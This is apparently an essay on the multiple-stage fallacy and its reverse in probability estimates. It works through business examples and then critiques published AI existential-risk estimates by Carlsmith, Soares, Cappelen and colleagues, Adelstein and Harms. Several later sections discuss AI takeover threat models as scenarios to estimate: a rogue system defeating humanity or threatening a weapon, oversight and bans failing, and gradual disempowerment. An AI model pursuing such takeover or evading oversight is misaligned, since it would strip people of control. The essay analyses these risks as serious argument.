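A critic can also check the highest probability a forecaster is willing to write down. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 35% from ten stages or 8% from twenty-four, however certain the outcome. Twenty-four stages have to average 99.6% to give a final answer of 90%. The critic could ask the forecaster to run the method on something nearly certain, split into as many stages as the disputed forecast, without adjusting the answer at the end. If he breaks "the shop on the corner opens tomorrow" into ten stages and gets 35%, he has shown that his numbers run low on long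 lists, and roughly how low. If he gets 97%, the critic needs a different objection. The forecaster may be more confident about shops than about the subject of his forecast, but he has shown that he will write high numbers when he thinks a stage deserves them.

### Six questions for the critic

Anyone judging a charge of multiple-stage fallacy can ask the person making it these questions. Most need only a one-sentence answer.

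1. *Which error is it?* The traveller's friend can say "you've missed a route". If he can't choose among the three errors, he may be reacting only to the fact that she multiplied or to the smallness of the number, and she has no reason yet to change anything. He may still have good evidence for a different total, in which case he should produce that instead.

2. *Where is it?* He might point to a stage, to an assumption behind several stages, or to the place where a route branches off. "Everywhere, a little" is an acceptable answer if it comes with a reason why the errors all go the same way. Without a location or such a reason, nobody can check the objection, although it could still be true.

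3. *How large is it?* A critic who shows that a stage is too low but won't say by how much has raised a doubt that could be worth half a point or fifty. The estimator should look at the stage again. He needn't accept that his conclusion is in trouble.

4. *What total follows?* The critic puts her new numbers through the same arithmetic. If she hasn't done this, she doesn't know whether her objection matters for the decision at hand, and it may turn out not to, as with the commenter's point about successful cryonics. If her corrected total is still far below the one she believes, her real disagreement is about something that she hasn't mentioned yet.

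5. *What would make you withdraw it?* The friend would drop the taxi if he learned that there was no taxi rank at the junction. A critic who can't think of anything that would change her mind would probably have made the same objection to a sound estimate, which makes her charge fully general.

6. *Do you apply it to estimates that you like?* If she doesn't, that lowers the weight of her general complaint about the method, but it doesn't refute anything specific. A biased friend can still be right about the taxi.

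The sixth question has some force in arguments about AI, where people on either side can write a list. Krishnan multiplied nine factors and got about 0.25% for the dangerous outcome. A reader replied with seven conditions for humanity to *survive* advanced AI, gave each a probability between 20% and 60%, and got 0.02%. The reader was showing that either side can argue this way, not endorsing the figure. The probabilities of disaster and survival should add up to 100%, but these two add up to about 0.27%. Anyone who rejects one of the lists because it multiplies many middling numbers has to reject the other for the same reason.

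*A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which the participants thought that Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, because in it humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. But they rejected simply switching to a pessimistic model in which survival needs many things to go right, and wanted to balance the two views. The same six questions can be asked of estimates that add up many paths, which can be too high.

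### A product launch

Suppose a small company plans to launch an electric kettle, and a manager estimates the chance of selling 1,000 by Christmas. The launch would cost £40,000 and success would bring in £120,000, so the launch is worthwhile only if the chance is better than one in three. She estimates the probability of each stage of the plan, assuming the earlier ones have gone well.

| Stage | Probability |
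|---|---|
| 1. The prototype passes its safety test | 80% |
| 2. The parts arrive by August | 80% |
| 3. The factory finishes the first batch by October | 80% |
| 4. A chain of shops agrees to stock the kettle | 70% |
| 5. The chain has it on the shelves by mid-November | 80% |
| 6. Shoppers buy 1,000 by Christmas | 90% |

The stage probabilities multiply to 26%, and she recommends cancelling the launch. The sales director, who wants it to go ahead, says "multiple-stage fallacy". She asks him which error he means, and the next day he names three.

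He starts with the fourth stage. Her 70% is the share of all new products that the chain accepts, including many that exist only as drawings. By stage four the kettle would have passed its safety test and 2,000 kettles would be in a warehouse, and the chain has accepted 17 of the last 20 products offered to it at that point. So the figure should be 85%, which raises the total to 31%. He is charging her with not conditioning on the earlier stages, and the manager can settle the charge by calling the chain's buyer.

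Then he merges the second and third stages. He asks her how likely it is that a finished batch will be ready by October, given a safe prototype. She says 75%, but her two separate estimates multiply to 64%, so one of these figures must be wrong. According to its order book, the factory finished 12 of its last 16 batches on time, counting delays in the supply of parts, so they agree on 75%. The overall estimate is now 37%.

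Finally, he points out that if the chain turns the kettle down, the company can sell it on its own website. There is a 60% chance of having a safe product and a finished batch, and a 15% chance that the chain then refuses. He thinks the website would sell 1,000 in 45% of those cases. Multiplying these adds about 4 percentage points, which brings the total to 41%.

The order of his corrections doesn't affect the final figure, but he can't calculate each gain against the original estimate and add them up. With her original numbers, the chain fails more often, so the website would have added 7 points. Raising the fourth stage's probability reduces the gain from this unlisted route, because the company needs the website less often when the chain succeeds more often.

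For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one correction. The director says he would withdraw the 85% if most of those 17 products came from suppliers the chain already knew. The fourth stage would then go back to 70%, the chain would contribute 30% and the website 8%, and the total would drop only to 38%, which is still above one in three. His weakest number is probably the 45% for the website, since the company has never sold anything online, but without the website the total would be 37% and the launch would still be worth it.

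The manager still has to ask the sixth question. All three of his corrections raise the total, and he looked for them because he wanted the launch. He never asked whether any of her figures was too high. She put the chance of the last stage, that shoppers buy 1,000 kettles in about six weeks, at 90%, but neither of them has sales records to support that. If the chance is 60% and everything else stays as he left it, the total falls to 29% and the launch is off again.

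## Whether listing many paths inflates an estimate

The sales director raised his estimate of the kettle's chances partly by adding a second way to sell it. He could also have added market stalls, a mail-order catalogue and a staff discount, each with a modest probability. If he had slightly overestimated each one, his total would have been much too high, even though no single figure looked unreasonable. An Effective Altruism Forum user called this "a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy".

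Someone who wants an outcome to seem likely can list many ways it could happen, give each a slightly inflated probability, and add the probabilities together. The individual figures look reasonable, as they do in a stepwise estimate, because most of them are neither very high nor very low.

The user had rarely seen anyone write out the paths to an outcome and add up their probabilities, since there are usually too many paths to list. People more often say that the case for the outcome "is disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would bring it about, and give no numbers. The user also points out that a disjunctive argument goes wrong only if someone overestimates the probabilities of the paths. That is right for paths that can't happen together, which is the case the post considers. If the paths can happen together, adding up even accurate probabilities gives too high a total.

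### How paths overlap

When paths are independent and each has probability p, the chance that at least one of n paths happens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because 1 − p is the chance that one path fails, and all n have to fail for the outcome not to happen. Suppose a café owner wants a rare coffee and has ten suppliers, each of whom has it in stock one week in ten. Adding gives 100%, but her real chance of finding some this week depends on how the suppliers get it.

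| How the suppliers get the coffee | Chance that at least one has it |
|---|---|
| An importer sends one sack a week to one of the ten, chosen at random | 100% |
| Each supplier orders separately | 65% |
| All ten buy from an importer who has it one week in ten | 10% |

She can get the right answer in every row by asking how likely each supplier is to have the coffee *given that those she has already tried are out*. If they all depend on one importer's stock, the second supplier's chance drops to zero. If there is one sack a week, the chance rises to one in nine for the second supplier and one in eight for the third, until the tenth is certain to have it.

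Even if she knows nothing about how the suppliers are linked, her chance can't be lower than that of the likeliest supplier or higher than the sum of all ten chances. This gives a quick check on claims that a case is disjunctive. If someone names ten paths and none is likelier than 1%, the chance that at least one of them works can't be more than 10%.

Small errors in the same direction build up across paths, as they do across the steps of a stepwise estimate. In the table, the paths are independent and each deserves a probability of 5%, but the forecaster gives each 10%.

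| Number of paths | Right total | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 26% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

A forecaster can avoid double counting by sorting the paths so that no event belongs to two of them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) do this in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They separate unintended cases from intended ones, then divide the intended ones by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. A forecaster can add the probabilities of these five pathways, though she can still overestimate each one.

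### One list, two framings

Critch and Tsimerman also remark that it is "tautological" that humanity must prevent all five pathways to survive. So their five ways to die are also five stages that humanity must get through to survive. If humanity had a 95% chance of avoiding each pathway, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, it would have a 77% chance of avoiding all five. At 80% each, it would have a 33% chance. They offer no such figures, and present the pathways as possibilities to avoid.

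This works for any list. "I'll be at the meeting only if all three of these go right" means the same as "I'll miss it if any of these three goes wrong". The traveller's 36% chance of making the meeting is a 64% chance of missing it, calculated from the same three numbers. Someone who lists many ways to fail has therefore also listed many stages for success, and every mistake in one list has a matching mistake in the other.

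| In a list of stages for success | In a list of ways to fail | Effect on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring that success at one stage makes the next likelier | Treating overlapping failures as separate | Too high |
| Overlooking a route around a stage | Counting a setback as fatal when it isn't | Too high |
| Writing 80% where 95% is right | Writing 20% where 5% is right | Too high |
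| Leaving out a stage that success needs | Leaving out a way to fail | Too low |

The taxi belongs in the second row. On the traveller's list, a late first train always makes her miss the meeting, but she doesn't miss it on a quarter of the days when that train is late.

The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse are the same mistakes, and the name depends on which outcome the forecaster was estimating. If one critic attributes a forecaster's 30% chance of survival to the multiple-stage fallacy, and another attributes his 70% chance of disaster to the reverse, they are making the same objection.

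### Two dozen changes at once

The imaginary dialogue about AI that Steven Byrnes commented on depends on this equivalence. Its characters are Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful. Doomimir distinguishes the time "Before", when AI systems are weaker than people and people can correct them, from the time "After", when they are stronger and nobody can. He says that nearly all systems that seem safe Before will want to kill people After, so people face a "first critical try" whether the change takes a day or a decade.

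Simplicia agrees the risk is real but asks why he is so sure it is high. A vast number of possible programs would fit a system's training data but behave bizarrely on any new input. Machine learning works anyway, because training favours simple solutions that carry over to new cases. If developers test and correct their systems carefully Before, the good behaviour might carry over too, just as engineers working on land can build machines that work in an aeroplane or a submarine.

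Doomimir asks, "Or in space, or inside the sun?" He supposes that two dozen things change between Before and After. Even if people foresee and prepare for three quarters of them, he argues, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and they will have no solutions for the other quarter.

Simplicia asks whether this isn't like the multiple-stage fallacy, which he has mocked elsewhere. She imagines someone splitting a claim that deserves 90% probability into 24 supposedly independent stages. Giving each stage 95% yields only 29% overall, and reaching 90% would require 99.6% for each stage, which sounds absurdly confident. She takes this as a clue that the stages aren't independent and that the list was a poor way to divide up the question.

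She also gives the example of programs that make pictures people enjoy. These exist, but a sceptic could once have argued that nobody would ever build one, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together, and nobody gets all of that right at the first attempt. She asks Doomimir whether he has a version of his argument that doesn't depend on 24 separate things each needing to go right with probability 99.6%. He replies that she was right that it was a stupid question. She hangs her head, then turns to the audience and asks whether they know the answer.

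Her question deserved a better reply, but the 99.6% doesn't show that the stages are linked. She got it by assuming that the claim deserves 90% confidence, but she and Doomimir disagree about humanity's chances in the first place. If the right overall figure is 29%, then 95% for each stage may be correct.

Her earlier point about training is stronger because it is about a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that good behaviour carries over well, so that each of the 24 changes is harmless with probability 99.8%, and an even chance that it carries over badly, so that each is harmless with probability 80%. The average for a single change is 89.9%, and raising that to the 24th power gives 8%. But the correct probability that all 24 are harmless is 48%, nearly all of it from the case in which good behaviour carries over well. On these assumptions, listing 50 changes instead of 24 would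 barely help Doomimir, who needs to show that good behaviour probably carries over badly.

One reader objected to the example of the picture programs because nobody built them in one try. The early ones made bizarre pictures, and developers improved them slowly, which was easy because a bad picture does no harm. Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that 24 problems are independent and that each attempt at one of them works half the time. With one attempt at each, the chance of solving all 24 is about 1 in 17 million. With ten attempts at each, it is 98%. So the success of these programs doesn't show that their problems were linked, because repeated attempts would explain it just as well.

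That makes Doomimir's claim that people get only one try very important, and another reader questioned it. Whether a system is lethal depends on people's defences. If methods of controlling AI improve fast enough, a system that would be lethal today won't be lethal when it arrives, and After might never come. The reader thought such fast improvement was as doubtful as solving the problem of AI's goals in time, unless developers slow down. But the argument is still different, because there would be no single moment when all 24 changes had to go well.

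### Soares's argument that ruin is disjunctive

Nate Soares has faced Simplicia's objection himself. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he put the chance that misaligned AI ruins humanity within our lifetimes above 90%. People kept asking how he could be so confident that humanity would hit such a narrow target. He answered that survival is the narrow target, because many things have to go right for it.

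He lists about fifteen, in three groups. First, the world has to be in a suitable state. Some plan for using early AGI (artificial general intelligence) must be able to prevent disaster, a leading organisation must accept the plan and have time to carry it out, and governments mustn't get in the way. Second, the technical work has to succeed. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organisation has to function. Its staff must care about safety in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and avoid leaking the technology.

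Soares gives no probabilities for these conditions. If they were independent, he could reach a low estimate without being very pessimistic about any of them, since fifteen conditions at 86% each leave a 10% chance of survival. But he doesn't claim that they are independent. He raises the objection that, after warning about the multiple-stage fallacy, he is now committing "the dual fallacy". He concedes that if humanity can solve one of these problems, it can probably solve others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He also concedes that however many problems he lists, that chance can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

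He just thinks this chance is small. The American government responded to COVID by banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He thinks most AI safety research doesn't even try to address the lethal problems. He also doubts that a small AI disaster would wake people up, given how they reacted to a pandemic. He says his whole argument would fail if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

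This answers the charge of ignoring overlap, but it leaves him with an argument about one variable, humanity's competence. If an incompetent humanity is almost certain to fail and a competent one has an 80% chance of surviving, the chance of survival is below 10% only if the chance that humanity is competent is below one in eight. The fifteen conditions help explain why an incompetent humanity would fail, but they are not evidence that humanity is incompetent. To judge that, a reader has to weigh the COVID response against successes like the ones Rohin Shah listed in the argument over Carlsmith's report, such as the absence of a nuclear war since 1945.

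His list is more vulnerable on whether each failure would be fatal. Soares admits that some conditions can stand in for others, so a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He also says people might avoid the problem altogether, for example by first copying a human brain into a computer, though he isn't hopeful. A reader called titotal noticed a bigger gap, which is that the list never states the premise that a rogue AI would defeat humanity, even though his estimate depends on that premise being nearly certain. If the conditions had a 95% chance of going wrong, but ruin followed only 60% of the time, the chance of ruin would be 57%.

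Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, defended the missing premise by arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook some 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. He acknowledged that this doesn't prove the same would happen in the physical sciences. His argument is about whether a path leads to ruin, which the word "disjunctive" doesn't address.

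Another forum user made this point more generally, with three conditions adapted from Soares's review of Carlsmith. In this example, humanity would be dead by 2070 if it had less than 20 years to prepare, if the technical problem wasn't fairly easy, or if researchers weren't competent about safety. To defend that "or", someone has to show that each condition makes disaster highly likely even when the other two go well. The user didn't think that having less than 20 years would be fatal if the problem was easy and the researchers were competent. Each path needed several further assumptions, all of which had to be true.

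One step of an argument can also be disjunctive when the conclusion is not. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the institute that Soares led, applies the word to the hypothesis that an AGI good at science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, on the grounds that any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. A reader can test that by imagining a system with only one of them. If the claim holds, AI is more likely to outperform people, but ruin still requires the system's goals to be bad and people's defences to fail.

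### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats the four layers of protection that Marco Grossi criticised (scientific barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight) as four ways for humanity to survive. Any one of these is enough, so the argument is disjunctive about survival and conjunctive about disaster, which requires all four to fail. They chose this framing partly to shift the burden of proof, because people who think the risk is small have to say which survival story they believe.

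They consider the next few thousand years, and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They then work out the chance of destruction that several imaginary people would assign. Each story's figure assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
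| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. They argue that someone who gives barriers and a ban at most an 80% chance combined has to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. The arithmetic is right, and it makes the disagreement specific enough to argue about. An optimist can reply that 75% is reasonable, and the debate then turns mainly to the paper's challenges to alignment and oversight.

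The paper's comparison of its two extremes shows how easily framing can mislead. It says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio of their probabilities of destruction. Their probabilities of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

With only four stories, errors spread across them have a limited effect on the estimate. If the pessimist's four stories each deserve 5%, the right chance of destruction is 81%, not 66%. Overlap between the stories can matter as much. Grossi also argues that a successful ban is itself a crude kind of oversight. If alignment and the ban have both failed, two of the three kinds of oversight he distinguishes have failed too. On his assumptions, oversight's chance of working falls from 50% to about 17%, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% rises to 10.4%. A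 failed attempt at a ban could also make oversight harder, because safety researchers would have lost funding and fallen behind.

Cappelen and colleagues rely on another list of paths in their case against oversight. Over thousands of years, they say, even small risks of destruction add up unless they are perfectly correlated. An independent risk of 0.1% each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. But suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI carries a 1% risk every year, and a 90% chance that it carries none. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the risk over a thousand years is only 10%. The higher figure requires new dangers to keep appearing, and they argue that this will happen because they expect safety methods to fall behind from time to time as AI systems gain new abilities.

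Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the Ruhr University Bochum, objected in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that the list is too short. He describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them uncontrolled and hostile to human aims, in which humanity survives because each system stops the others from taking over. This doesn't fit any of the four stories well. Like Grossi, he thinks that adding a catch-all story doesn't solve the problem. Dung treats a list of survival stories as giving an upper bound on the risk, because people who leave out ways to survive overestimate it. He treats the more usual list of destruction stories as giving a lower bound, because leaving some out leads to an underestimate. He recommends making both lists, because a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one estimate is wrong.

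Carlsmith's revised figure, above 10% by 2070, can serve as a lower bound, and it is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25% over thousands of years. The two estimates are consistent only if they use different definitions of catastrophe, which they may, because Cappelen and colleagues don't count a mere loss of political control. Dung's bounds also account only for missing stories, so someone who overrates each survival story can get an "upper bound" far below the real risk.

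In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their method gives an upper bound and were happy to add a fifth story about many AI systems. They doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for a reason not on the list, but that would be odd.

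The arithmetic supports them. If the fifth story has a 20% chance of saving humanity once the other four have failed, the risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. Halving the risk would take a 50% chance. The analogy is weaker, because hosts know from experience why guests stay away, and nobody has experience of surviving superhuman AI.

### "You are just listing paths"

Without further detail, the complaint that listing many paths inflates an estimate is as fully general as "multiple-stage fallacy", because a critic can make it about any disjunctive argument, sound or not. In a room of 23 people there are 253 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday. The formula for independent paths gives a 50% chance that at least one pair does, close to the exact answer of 50.7%. Bar-Hillel's experiments would lead us to expect people to feel that this is too high, but listing the paths is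 correct here.

A long list of paths can still add up to a small probability. A reader of the American writer Richard Hanania pointed out that there are infinitely many ways for a falling brick to kill someone today, yet the chance is tiny. But a forecaster unwilling to assign any of those ways less than 1% would reach at least 63% after listing only a hundred, if he treated them as independent.

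The reader was commenting on a sceptic's list of arguments. Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* asks people to judge sceptics of AI doom by all their arguments together, not by their average quality. Soares's logic is the same with the sides reversed, because doom requires all the sceptic's arguments to fail. If there are ten arguments, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance of doom is at most 35% if they are independent, but as much as 90% if they are all right or wrong together. Someone who dismisses Soares's argument merely because it is a list has to dismiss Hanania's as well.

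The six questions for a critic apply here with little change, but anyone who claims that a case is disjunctive should first say what each path is, whether it would be enough if everything else went well, how likely it is, and how likely it would still be if the other paths had failed. Titotal's objection to Soares was about whether the paths were enough, and Simplicia's to Doomimir was about how they were linked, so the two objections need different answers.

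Starting with the most likely path is best because the total can't be lower than that path's probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that researchers miss a lethal problem, and a 90% chance that this would be fatal even if everything else went well. Her total is then at least 63%, whatever she thinks about the other fourteen conditions or how they overlap. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the 70% or the 90%. If her most likely path is only 5%, she needs at least thirteen such paths, with almost no overlap, to reach the same total.

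## Two disputes over AI risk estimates, judged by these tests

In two recent disputes over AI risk, a critic alleged a "multiple-stage fallacy" and then named a specific stage. Yudkowsky made the charge against Carlsmith's 5% estimate in 2025, and Max Harms made it against a newer estimate of 2.6% in early 2026. Readers can judge how well each critic argued without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

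### Carlsmith's 80%

The 2025 exchange took place under a LessWrong essay about "moderates" in AI safety, people who look for cheap precautions that AI companies might adopt instead of campaigning for radical change. Yudkowsky asked how moderates at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that he thought even other people could now see were absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate", which he said involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". (Agentic AI makes and carries out plans instead of just answering questions.) His explanation was that moderates get selected for believing nice-sounding things.

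Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "false as stated". Carlsmith gave 80% to premise 2, that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, but people can try to build something without a strong incentive. APS systems are also a much narrower class than agentic AI, because making and carrying out plans is only one of the three things Carlsmith requires of them. Yudkowsky accepted the correction "as to these simple facts" and said he had been posting from his phone.

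Greenblatt thought Carlsmith's report did suffer from the fallacy, and said he had thought so when it came out. As an example, he said that AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. That route to takeover bypasses premise 2, and the report doesn't list it.

Yudkowsky's comment was inaccurate, but he had named a stage and given its number, so Greenblatt could find the inaccuracy by looking up premise 2. Readers could not have checked the comment this way if it had contained only the label and the 5%.

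Naming the stage also lets us calculate how much it matters. Greenblatt said he would put premise 2 at about 90%, and later that he might go to 95%. Those figures raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 5.8% and 6.1%, and even 100% gives only 6.4%. So if Yudkowsky had described the premise correctly, and it deserved near certainty, he would have found an error of little more than one percentage point.

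Greenblatt's route could matter more, but he didn't say by how much. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13% chance that APS systems are feasible but the strong incentives are missing (65% × 20%). If catastrophe is as likely in that case as when the incentives are strong, the route adds 1.3 points and the total is again 6.4%. The total is 8.4% if catastrophe follows a quarter of the time, and 18% if it always follows. The point or two that Carlsmith would have added for catastrophes outside his premises may already cover some of this.

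One participant offered Greenblatt a bet on his 90%, asking whether he meant 90% in retrospect, since people were "clearly trying to do this right now". The participant suggested counting the premise as true if people spent more than $1 billion a year on the goal, with a third party to adjudicate. Greenblatt replied that by strong incentives he meant much more than $1 billion, and that the premise was about the time when APS systems become feasible. By then, he said, some other kind of AI might look more competitive, such as one that doesn't model the effects of gaining power over people. He also wanted to exclude a world in which the strong incentives appear only long after other systems have replaced human intellectual work.

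So the gap between 90% and near certainty was largely about what "strong incentives" means. The participant who offered the bet had searched Carlsmith's report for two minutes without finding much of a definition. This ambiguity is a fair criticism of the estimate, because two people who agree about what AI companies are doing could still give premise 2 different probabilities. The participants noticed it only because they were arguing about a particular stage and had to agree on what would settle a bet.

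Yudkowsky could say that he mentioned the 80% as a symptom of bad thinking, not because it had much effect on the total. One commenter defended him along these lines by comparing the mistake to a faulty line in an accepted mathematical proof. Mathematicians find the line only after a counterexample turns up years later, but a careful reader could have spotted it from the start. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was pointing to a similar failure of reasoning, not a shortage of evidence. Another commenter objected that people who call a mistake obvious after the event are open to hindsight bias, and that "the time to show that something is obvious is before reality reveals the answer".

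The comparison with a proof doesn't fit this case well. The mathematicians find a line that really is faulty, but Yudkowsky had misread the line he pointed to. There is no counterexample yet either, since Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070. Something like premise 2 has happened, but Carlsmith had put it at 80%, so this favours a rival who had said 99% by only 0.99 to 0.8, or about 1.2 to 1. If premises 1 and 2 are now treated as certain, Carlsmith's other four numbers multiply to 9.9%, which is close to the "above 10%" that he adopted in 2022.

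### Adelstein's five stages

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, reached his 2.6% in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the chance of each, assuming the others had failed. His list is a set of survival stories, like the one by Cappelen and his colleagues.

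| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Total if this had no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.6% |
| Researchers find better ways to make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.6% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 40% | 6.5% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 3.2% |

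Multiplying the third column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%. The last column shows the most a critic can gain by disputing a single row. Convincing Adelstein only that ordinary training has no chance of making AI safe would raise his estimate to 8.6%. A critic has to change at least two rows to get him above 10%.

Adelstein doesn't find 2.6% reassuring. He compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old, which he guesses would kill you about 3% of the time. On 20 January, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI could defeat humanity from 70% to 80%, after learning that AI models could probably run on an ordinary PC. With the other rows at their current values, that change moves his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

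Adelstein answered the charge of multiple-stage fallacy in advance, in a passage that Harms quotes. He agreed that someone who combines enough stages with "faux modesty" about each can make almost any event sound improbable, but said he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages. In Silver's forecast, he argued, a Trump who had got through three stages would very likely get through them all. By contrast, he thought it far from guaranteed that everyone dies, even if people have built misaligned agents and had no warning.

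This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he multiplied absolute probabilities. But Adelstein also makes an argument that depends only on the number of stages. Even if each of the five has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all do is 59%, and at 80% each it is about one in three. He uses a similar argument against people he respects who put the risk much higher, such as the philosopher Toby Ord at about 10% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at about a third. He says that if we take "the outside view" on each step, judging it roughly and from a distance, many steps are very uncertain, so we should still end up near his figure. He could say this about any claim with five steps, true or false, so his argument is as general as the "multiple-stage fallacy" label.

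### Harms's general complaint

Harms thinks that Adelstein makes all three of the errors that Yudkowsky named. He objects most strongly to taking the outside view on each step, which he calls "exactly the kind of nonsense move" that the multiple-stage fallacy is meant to warn people about. He imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for a hundred years by taking the years one at a time. She knows nothing in particular about 2093, but a 99% chance of survival feels reasonable. Doing the same for every year gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

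The arithmetic is right, and the example is fair to both sides because its list of stages makes disaster look *more* likely. It shows that a number can sound modest and still be no evidence. But the example depends on having a hundred stages. Five stages at 99% give 95%, so a list as short as Adelstein's needs much larger errors to go badly wrong. Adding ten percentage points to every number in the third column of his table raises the total from 2.6% to 7.2%. To refute Adelstein's estimate, Harms has to show that some of the numbers in it are too low, and he spends most of his essay trying to do so.

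Harms also argues from Adelstein's total estimate of 2.6%. He thinks Adelstein is more confident that things will be fine than the average expert, and should be closer to Ord. A reader replied that the median in a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers was 5%, which is pretty close to Adelstein's figure, and that expert forecasters put the risk below 1%. Harms answered that he meant the factor of two between 5% and 2.6%.

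Another reader thought the two men were using "confidence" differently. If someone gives an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, we call the forecaster wildly overconfident, even though 55% is close to a coin toss, because it is far higher than we would have expected beforehand. Adelstein may well mean this when he calls Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident, so he isn't necessarily being inconsistent when he puts survival at 97%. Harms called this a good point and said he would ask Adelstein what he meant.

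The totals are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Harms says anyone who puts the odds of doom below 5%, given that somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's 2.6%, divided by the 0.9 probability of that condition, becomes 2.9%. That figure covers only misaligned AI, whereas Harms says the book's warning would be just as true if people used the AI to kill everyone.

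### The routes that Harms adds

Harms mentions several ways to reach disaster that he thinks Adelstein's five stages miss.

The easiest route to check is misuse, in which somebody builds an AI that obeys its owners and the owners use it for something horrific. Harms acknowledges that Adelstein had already put about 8% on AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which the 2.6% excludes by definition. The two figures add up to about 10.6%, which is near Ord's estimate and more than twice Harms's minimum. Adelstein hadn't overlooked misuse. He and Harms were estimating different outcomes, and much of the argument about whether Adelstein is too optimistic disappears once both estimates cover the same outcome.

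Harms also worries that most superintelligent systems might be safe while a single rogue one seizes control, for example by threatening to release a weapon that could kill all life. Whether this route is missing depends on how we read Adelstein's second row. Before publishing, Harms paraphrased the five stages, and Adelstein agreed that the paraphrase was accurate. Under this paraphrase, ordinary training succeeds if the large majority of powerful AIs end up aligned, "such that there's no existential threat". By that wording, training hasn't succeeded if one rogue system can destroy everyone, so Harms should be arguing that 70% is too high.

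His best candidate is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose out to AI systems bit by bit, or give up more and more of what makes them human to keep up. This could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted, and there might never be a frightening incident that made people shut anything down. It therefore avoids three of the five obstacles on Adelstein's list. If it ends in permanent disempowerment, it belongs in Adelstein's total. Harms gives no probability for it. If it accounted for a third of the risk from misaligned or uncontrolled AI, the 2.6% would become 3.9%. If it accounted for three quarters, the figure would be about 10%.

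He adds that a list of reasons why humans stay in power can't be complete, because some reasons are unknown. That is true of any list, and he doesn't quantify this effect either.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Harms's most useful objection is about the two rows on making AI safe. Adelstein gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough. By this he means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. If this fails, he gives researchers a 70% chance of finding better methods in time. But one of his reasons for the second 70% is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, and the second 70% applies only if they have already tried that and it hasn't worked.

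This is a failure to condition on an earlier stage, and it's easy to check because Harms quotes the sentence. It also shows why it wasn't enough for Adelstein to say he was conditioning. Perhaps his number was conditional, but some of the reasons he gave for it didn't assume the earlier stage had happened.

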